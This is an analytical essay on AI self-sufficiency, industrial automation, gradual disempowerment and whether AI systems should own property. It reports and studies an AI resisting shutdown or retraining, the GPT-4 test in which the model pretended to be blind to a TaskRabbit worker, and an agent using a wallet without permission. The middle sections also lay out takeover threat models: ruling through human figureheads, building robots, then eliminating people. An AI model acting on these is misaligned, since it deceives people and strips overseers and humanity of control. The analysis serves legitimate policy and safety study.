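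Closure measured by weight also doesn't show how hard the remaining parts are to make. A microchip weighs very little, but making one takes some of the most complicated machines in the world. A factory could make 99.9% of itself by weight and still depend on people for every chip.

For these reasons, the group thought that importing the last 5–10% might often be more sensible than making it. A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with machines that can make only some of their own parts. People would land about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon and operate it remotely at first. Over about 20 years, the machines would move toward making all their own parts.

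Earth's industrial economy as a whole makes all of its own machines, with people doing much of the work. The NASA group didn't know how small an economy could be and still do this, but it was already clear that factories could use far fewer people. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned a factory where robots would make other robots. It would start with 100 supervisors and expand to 200, less than a tenth of the staff of an ordinary factory with the same output. The factory would still need those supervisors, as well as suppliers of metal, chips and electricity.

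### Would an AI that killed everyone destroy itself?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, published the reply that such an AI would probably doom itself as well. The argument has six steps:

1. AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair.
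2. Their processors last about five to seven years.
3. Making new processors requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, in different parts of the world.
4. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.
5. Killing these people would therefore destroy what keeps the AI running.
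6. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason not to kill everyone until it can do all of this work itself.

An AI might learn to do the work that keeps it running, but it couldn't be sure of its skills without practising them. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. An AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

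A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it leaves out "obvious partial mitigations" and any discussion of how an AI would try to solve these problems. An AI wouldn't need to run the entire supply chain on the first day if it expected to rebuild the parts it needed before its stockpiles ran out and its existing robots wore out.

Suppose a million processors are left, and they fail at random after an average of six years. If 10,000 are enough to direct the rebuilding, the AI has about 28 years before too few are left. At roughly a kilowatt each, including cooling, 10,000 processors use 10 megawatts, which a large solar farm with batteries could supply. Many solar installations switch off when the grid fails, so the AI would need robots to rewire them. The robots might run out first, since today's robots need frequent repairs.

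The AI also wouldn't have to be certain of success. AI Impacts treats the gamble as an unacceptable risk for an AI with long-term goals, but that depends on the alternative. An AI that saw a 30% chance of rebuilding might take the risk if it expected people to shut it down next month anyway. The argument is strong for today's AI systems, which have few capable robots, but it weakens as people build more robots and automate more factories, even if no AI ever practises in secret.

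### A ten-year forecast and a fifty-year forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has made a forecast about self-sufficient AI populations. Cotra defines such a population as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would first have to keep their machines running. To multiply, they could begin by making their software more efficient, but would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres and power plants. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short.

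In early 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. On this view, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep going for centuries. In the same post, Cotra wrote that a leading model couldn't yet, for example, run a profitable vending machine.

The definition depends on which machines exist as well as on how capable the AI is. A model that could run a power plant would not meet it if people still did all the maintenance and there were no robots to take over. Cotra expects this gap to last no more than a couple of years, because companies that make AI and chips will compete to automate their own work.

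The journalist Timothy Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. He expected AI to think well enough much earlier, but thought building and maintaining the machines would take decades.

### Hands and repairs

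Lee's first doubt is about robots' hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up an object without crushing it, which is still difficult for robots. Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars.

Hands are probably the smaller obstacle. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

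Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, while a robot might wear out an elbow motor after a week. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend once good robots were in production and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably at that stage, but said this wouldn't make the robots easy to repair.

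If companies make 10,000 capable robots this year and double production annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, which fits Cotra's estimate that an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee's estimate of 100 million to a billion would take about 14 to 17 years to reach. If each robot lasts one year, about half of those ever made will be working at any time, so reaching a given number of working robots takes one more year. If each lasts a week, it takes almost seven more years, unless somebody repairs them.

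Lee also doubts that companies will want robots that can do everything. For most tasks, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid robot, as long as a person puts a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire people for the rest, much as Waymo keeps a few remote agents for a large fleet. If he is right, output could grow enormously without AI becoming self-sufficient, because the people who remain would cost too little to be worth replacing.

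### Knowledge and profit

Some of what workers know has never been written down. For example, one engineer in Taiwan may be the person who knows which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. By this estimate, the AI in the earlier example, which had 28 years' worth of processors, might run out before it learned to make more.

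Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because it is profitable, so AI systems will have much of the knowledge that only people have now. Cotra also argues that future systems may be able to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, even if they do the job badly at first. Both replies depend on AI systems having years of practice in real factories before people disappear.

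The two also disagree about how profitable this automation would be. Lee asked whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers, because if not, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to open new plants elsewhere. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that a shortage of physical labour was limiting their construction.

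The incentive to automate is weaker further down the supply chain. A company may save very little by automating the last worker's job at a small mine, even if a chip factory needs the mine's output. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, because nobody would have to design a separate machine for each minor job. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends heavily on such robots. Lee would take rapid growth in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would expect people to remain essential.

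### How many people, and where

Cotra and Lee both think AI systems could depend on fewer people long before they can do without people entirely. Cotra describes people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, so any able-bodied person could do the job without special training. Lee thinks this could be possible at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Some AI agents, such as Luna in San Francisco, already hire people for physical work.

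Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need to keep existing. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee first guessed tens of millions, and later said he didn't know, but that it was more than thousands because people would be needed in so many places. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there when a robot gets stuck. If AI systems depended on 20,000 mines, factories, power stations and other sites, and each needed one person at all hours, covering every shift would take about five people per site, or 100,000 in total, even if those people had almost nothing to do.

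Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running. Nobody seems to have counted them, and Cotra would like researchers to map which jobs people and machines do at each stage. The total also depends on whether it includes people who support these workers indirectly, such as the farmers who feed chip engineers and the people who make the farmers' tractors.

If the number today is 30 million, automating 99% of the work leaves 300,000 people. If AI production then grows tenfold, it needs 3 million. Even without growth, getting down to 1,000 people would require automating 99.997% of the work. So Lee can expect almost all the work to be automated and still think AI will need people for a long time.

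### The industrial explosion

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described how physical production might speed up dramatically in an "industrial explosion". AI systems would first direct human workers, and later robots would build factories that make more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow with ordinary technology.

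Building more factories today is of limited use, because there aren't enough workers to run them. If robots did all the work, an economy could put most of its output into more machines and robots. For an economy that makes only one good, the fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a) ÷ k − d,

where a is the share of output that production uses up, k is the value of the machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, and d is the fraction of them that wears out each year. If a is 0.5, k is $0.70 and d is 0.1, the growth rate is about 0.61 a year, and the economy doubles in a little over a year.

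Binder did the full calculation with US government data on what about 400 industries buy from one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer account, adds the obstacles one at a time. These are the results for factories running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency:

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
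| Robots and their computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots makes little difference because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 of human labour an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The transition would still take several years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them.

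Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, as a post introducing Forethought's podcast with him fairly points out. The calculation assumes the full automation that Lee doubts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the history of US automation to argue that "weak links", tasks that stay slow while others speed up, would limit the growth. If people must still do 5% of the work, an economy with the same number of workers can grow at most 20-fold, however fast its machines are.

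Binder accepts this limit but doesn't think it matters much, because workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining 5%. By the time the economy had grown 20-fold, somebody would probably have automated those jobs too. If the economy doubled every 14 months, engineers would have about five years to do it. This argument is reasonable for jobs that need only more engineering to automate, but it is less convincing if, as Lee suspects, some tasks need a material that can repair itself as skin does.

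In the meantime, the people doing the last 5% of the work could stop everything if they all refused to work. Each of them would have little power alone, because anyone whose job had disappeared could replace them. In Emerson's terms, only a coalition would have power, and it would have to include the unemployed.

### Losing control while people still do the work

People could lose control of AI systems long before those systems could keep running without human help. Cotra notes that AI systems might take over and stay in control while people still performed essential physical tasks. The systems could force some people to help and persuade or pay others.

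Getting enough people to cooperate becomes easier as the number of necessary people falls. If AI systems need 30 million of the 40 million workers who can do the jobs, three in four must cooperate. If they need 1,000 out of 100,000, one in a hundred is enough, and those people might believe in the cause or just want the money. This is why Cotra cares whether AI depends on a million people or a thousand. An AI that gives instructions through an earpiece has even more people to choose from, because its helpers need no training.

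AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it hard to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, because they are spread across the world. That is true today if the AI has to do it openly, but most of these people would help it without meaning to. A line worker who repairs a cable helps supply power to hospitals and homes as well as data centres, and can't easily withhold that work from the data centres without withholding it from everyone else on the same grid.

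*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes one possible order of events. An AI first takes over one country through human figureheads, then has robots build more robots there, and attacks the rest of the world only when it no longer needs people. The AI is most vulnerable during the second step, because other countries could notice the construction and bomb it. Needing people gives an AI a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them free, and an AI that was content to rule over them could skip the last two steps.

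### When institutions no longer need people

Dependence also protects people from their own institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Even cruel governments have relied on human labour, and they have tended to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

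If AI does most of the work, this protection weakens even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to faster companies that don't. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

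Wages could rise while this happened. Trammell and Korinek conclude that self-replicating machines would sharply lower labour's share of income but could either raise or lower wages. Suppose an economy's income grows from $100 to $2,000 while the share paid to workers falls from 60%, roughly the American figure, to 6%. Total wages double, from $60 to $120. But if the government taxes all income at the same rate, a general strike would put only 6% of its revenue at risk, down from 60%. In Emerson's terms, workers would have lost most of their power over the state even though they were richer.

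Binder makes a similar argument and compares the result to countries whose rulers live on oil money and can ignore their people. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. People may therefore keep rights that they won when the state needed them. However, the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and engineers, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

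Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by its own logic. In their account, each loss of human influence leads to further losses, and nothing counteracts them. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it. Their expectations could change events before the technology does, just as a bank can fail because customers who fear its failure withdraw their money. The resulting conflict could slow AI, redirect it or send different countries down different paths.

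This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic pressure would also weaken the governments and cultures through which people might notice the problem and coordinate. Success also depends largely on when people act. Binder thinks that factories might need more workers during the first years of an industrial boom, so a strike would then be unusually costly to employers. But wages would also be high and growth visible in those years, so workers might see little reason to strike.

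## Whether AI systems should be allowed to own money

At present the law doesn't let AI systems own anything, which gives people a means of control over them besides human labour. Some legislators and scholars want to keep it that way, while others argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property and enforce contracts.

### Controlling money and owning it

An AI agent with the key to a wallet controls the money in it, but owning the money also means being able to go to court when somebody takes it. If a thief copies the key to a wallet and takes the $300 in it, the thief controls the money but doesn't own it. The agent can't sue, because the law treats software as property. Its operator can sue, and can also take the $300 from the agent without breaking any law.

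The art project terra0 shows how much a program can arrange without owning anything. In 2016 a group of artists in Berlin proposed a forest that would buy itself:

1. The founders buy a piece of forest and put a smart contract in charge of it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The forest owes the founders the purchase price.
2. Images from drones or satellites show how much timber the forest can spare.
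3. The program sells licences to cut that amount.
4. The income pays for upkeep and gradually repays the founders.
5. Once the debt is gone, the forest owns itself and can save up for more land.

Code can handle the sales and the repayments, but it can't complete the last step, which is to take ownership of the land. Land in Germany changes hands only when an official enters the new owner in the land register, and the owner has to be a person or a legal entity. The founders, or a company they set up, would have to stay in the register, and the registered owner can sell the land.

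Code also has trouble enforcing a logging agreement. Xu describes agents that hire one another through smart contracts, which release the payment when the worker submits a cryptographic proof that the job is done. That can work for a calculation, but a logger who cuts twice the agreed number of trees leaves no cryptographic evidence of it. Somebody would have to visit the forest to check, and only the registered owner could sue.

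In 2014 New Zealand's parliament made Te Urewera, a forest and former national park, a legal entity that holds the title to its own land. A board of people acts on its behalf.

### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern suggested in the mid-2010s that software might not need a parliament. A limited liability company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its members, the people who own it, write most of its internal rules. Bayern's method has four steps:

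1. A person sets up a company and is its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement, its internal rulebook, commits it to doing whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person puts money into the company and then resigns.
4. The company carries on with no members, and the program runs it.

The program would still not be a legal person, but the company would be, so the program could buy and sell through it. The obvious obstacle is that a model law adopted by many US states dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't on the model law's list of rules that such agreements can't change. If a court disagreed, two companies could each become the only member of the other.

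No court seems to have ruled on this, and a judge could well decide that legislators never meant to allow a company with no owner. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted in 2018 that the method could work and was worried by that. Criminals would find such companies useful because nobody can imprison a program, and US states that compete for registration fees would be slow to ban them.

The company would also still need people. US states require it to have a registered agent, someone with an address in the state who receives legal papers. A US bank has to identify at least one person who controls the company before opening an account. Xu similarly points out that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

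A program could get around this by using a nominee, a person who is formally a member or director and signs whatever the program drafts. Firms already sell this service to human clients. But the nominee would have legal power over the company and could take its money, so the program would depend on someone it has less reason to trust than its sponsor.

Wyoming has gone part of the way toward letting AI systems own money. Since 2021 it has let smart contracts manage a type of limited liability company, as long as somebody can update the contracts. The company still needs a registered agent, and the law dissolves it if it does nothing for a year.

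### US state laws on AI personhood

At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and also ruled it out for animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2023 North Dakota changed its definition of a person to exclude much the same things. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, plants or bodies of water. These laws are partly a reaction to places like New Zealand that have granted personhood to natural features. They would rule out personhood for both terra0's forest and the software meant to manage it.

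Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, managing a company or owning property, including bank accounts and digital assets. A person or organisation would own anything an AI system produced or held, and would be responsible for any harm the system caused. The bill was still in a House committee at the end of 2025.

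The three laws already in force probably don't affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company. The Ohio bill would, since it bars AI from running a company. None of these measures would stop an agent in Idaho from spending the stablecoins in its wallet as easily as an agent anywhere else. The law only determines who can go to court over them.

### The case for AI property rights

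Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that leaving advanced AI without rights is dangerous for people. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. They write about future systems with three features:

- Their goals conflict to some extent with human goals.
- They reason strategically, which means they predict what people will do and plan around it.
- They have "moderate power": people can't reliably control them, but they would run a real risk in a fight with humanity.

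The argument does not depend on whether such a system is conscious or can suffer. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems low in power because people can turn them off.

Under current law, the company that makes an AI system may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals only partly match the company's, the company has good reason to do so, and the system has good reason to stop it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between AI systems and humans. Each player can either leave the other alone or attack, which means putting the other permanently out of action. Attacks by humans include shutting AI systems down, retraining them and taking total control of them.

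| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Suppose humans and AI must each choose whether to attack the other, in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here are invented, and only their order matters. If humans attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

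Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted helps only in some versions of the game. Under such a right, humans would exploit the AI but treat it well enough that it would rather obey than fight. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans must get more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone, so the two payoffs must add up to more than 4,000. With 5,000 to divide, Salib and Goldstein give 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans, and peace holds. If the winner of a one-sided attack gets only 3,999, no division meets both conditions.

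### How repeated trade changes the game

Trade creates value. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Today nobody could enforce that deal for the AI, and the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, as companies already can.

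In their model, each side earns 3 from every trade, while a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000. But trade can continue, whereas an attack can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because the victim of a breach would have no court left to sue in. Ordinary courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as those for vaccines. Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

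The result depends on how long each player expects the trading to last. Suppose the trading has some chance of stopping for good after each round, perhaps because a new government cancels all AI contracts. A player can then expect a total of 3 divided by that chance.

| Chance that trade stops after each round | Average number of rounds | Expected total for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
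| 0.05% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 |

Trade beats a surprise attack only if the chance of trade ending in each round is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein omit this discounting and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is wrong if the risk stays constant, because at 0.1% the expected total from trade never exceeds 3,000, however many rounds the rules allow. Bigger or more frequent trades would help, as would a legal system that both sides expect to last.

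Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the trading must also have no known last round. If both sides knew that people would have nothing left to sell after round 2,000, each would plan to attack in that round. Expecting this, each would do better to attack in round 1,999, and so on back to the first.

Even in the version of the game where rights make peace possible, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a player who expects an attack should still strike first. Peace therefore also requires each side to believe that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein see this as another reason to change the law, since publicly granting rights would show AI systems what people intend to do.

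### Does property pay for independence?

The most direct objection to letting AI systems own money is that they could buy what they need to escape human control, such as computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights can't make conflict more likely. At worst, rights delay the conflict until the AI is stronger. This worst case would require an AI that starts with moderate power, grows much more powerful by using its property, and ends up with nothing to fear or gain from people.

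The case for rights depends heavily on the claim that conflict is almost certain without them. If people would have an even chance of winning an early conflict and no chance of winning a late one, rights make people safer only if they cut the chance of conflict by more than half. That may be easy if the chance is close to 100%, as in the model. Someone who thinks companies will mostly control their systems might put the chance at 10%, and would then want strong evidence that rights would bring it below 5%.

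Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI system could lose its property for improving itself without human oversight or for buying weapons or influence, and it would have to keep records of how it used its computing power. It would have no right to privacy or to copy itself. These rules seem sensible but hard to enforce, because an AI system that can pay for a server can copy itself there.

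A peaceful settlement could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that each side is equally likely to win and that would destroy a fifth of all resources, leaving the rest to the winner. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. Both sides would still prefer a peaceful split, but people might have to accept little more than 8%.

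Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, because a system with little power can't do much harm with money. But they also count an AI as already moderately powerful if it needs only some extra resources to become a serious threat. By that definition, nobody can be sure an AI is harmless enough to own money before it owns any.

### Trade without anything to sell

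Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept this and respond with comparative advantage, the economic principle that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if you are better at the job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it can use its chips for something more valuable.

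Whether AI systems should be allowed to own money depends on what they are short of. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, because it would use less energy than a person does. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people without any.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a minimum wage. If an AI could do an hour of server maintenance itself using computing time worth $2 to it, it won't pay a person more than $2 for that work. The model also treats humanity as one player. In a real economy, trade would give the AI a reason to protect only the people whose work it needs, who could number in the thousands. This loss of bargaining power threatens people whether or not the AI has rights.

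Letting AI systems own property might protect people who have nothing to sell. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems that own property will have reason not to take anyone else's, because one that lets others rob humans could be robbed next. This is plausible if there are many AI owners and none is strong enough to defend its property alone, but less so if they can agree to protect only AI owners.

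Salib and Goldstein mention that the Inquisition in Portugal confiscated the wealth of merchants from Jewish families. Foreign merchants noticed the danger and became reluctant to trade with Portugal, but the confiscations continued.

### Ways to keep agents dependent

Other proposals leave ownership with people and limit what an agent can do with their money. Most suit today's agents, which earn little and can be switched off.

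One safeguard is a spending cap, which limits how much money an agent can waste. In 2026 Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many websites, proposed a design for agent wallets with such a cap. If an agent may spend $20 a day and nobody notices a problem for 91 days, as happened with the wallet that an OpenAI model used without permission, it can waste at most $1,820. An agent can still do harm within the cap, because $20 is enough to register a web address for a fake bank. The cap also covers only that wallet, and an agent that can run code can create another within seconds and ask its customers to pay into it.

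Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are instructions that a person signs cryptographically. If the person is present, they approve the final basket and price. If not, they sign the limits in advance, for example two concert tickets for no more than $150 before Friday. The seller and the payment company can check the signature and, in a dispute, see what the person agreed to. With that limit, an agent can't buy a $900 ticket from a seller who asks for a mandate. A fraudster can still trick the agent into paying $150 for worthless tickets, and a seller who accepts x402 payments from any wallet may never ask for a mandate.

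In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computers, to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it hadn't adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The models in AISI's 2025 tests struggled with identity checks, so an agent with money and no human helper might well fail one. But the agent could pay a person to open the account, or find a host abroad that doesn't check. Checks on cloud companies also wouldn't stop an agent from buying graphics cards from a shop or breaking into computers.

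Authorities can also have an agent's stablecoins frozen, so it can't pay next month's rent. But they first have to identify the agent's address, and freezing doesn't work on ether or bitcoin.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, which would let courts fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay for harm). Insurers would have a reason to charge more for agents that nobody monitors, which might lead operators to accept caps and keep logs. However, an agent already operating outside the law won't buy insurance.

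Legal personality could also shield people from liability. If a developer gave a risky business to an agent with a $10,000 bond, a victim who lost $50,000 would be $40,000 short. Qu and colleagues therefore want an agent's backers to remain liable too. Courts already consider claims against the people behind the software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide, without deciding whether they were to blame.

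Continuing liability for what an agent does gives an identifiable company with assets a strong reason to be careful. It does little to deter someone who releases an agent anonymously. It also becomes harder to apply once the agent has rewritten its own code and made copies, because a victim would have to show that the developer's actions, perhaps years earlier, led to the harm done by a distant copy.

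*Beyond Control* argues that civil penalties can deter an AI only if it has something to lose, which is an argument for letting it own property. A bond would also give it something to lose, without giving it money to spend freely. But neither would deter an AI that ignores possible losses, as the larger models in Hansen and colleagues' simulation apparently did.

### Agents that hire people

A spending cap or a frozen account restricts the agent itself, but an agent can also act through people. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind, according to Salib and Goldstein.

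AI agents can already hire people for jobs in the physical world through platforms such as RentAHuman. Qu and colleagues worry that agents with their own income could employ people on a large scale to keep themselves running. They also imagine an agent that sells drugs and recruits people to deliver them.

The courier in that case would be guilty of a crime if they knew what was in the parcel. If the agent split the job among five people whose tasks each looked harmless, possibly none of them would be guilty, and the police would have to look for whoever launched the agent. The platform is easier to find, and it could check who is behind each agent and refuse suspicious jobs, although an agent could then advertise somewhere else.

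For ordinary work, the law is fairly clear as long as the agent has an operator. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract on behalf of the person who uses it, even if that person never sees the terms. An operator whose agent promises a worker $50 therefore owes the $50. The attendants in Luna's shop can presumably turn to Andon Labs if something goes wrong.

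If an agent has no operator, the worker has nobody to sue. A smart contract could hold the $50 until the job is done, which protects the worker's pay if both sides can agree on what "done" means. The contract wouldn't cover a hospital bill if the worker fell off a ladder. A platform could solve this problem by accepting only agents with a named operator and insurance. Salib and Goldstein's approach would let the worker sue the agent itself, which would help only if the agent had enough money to pay.
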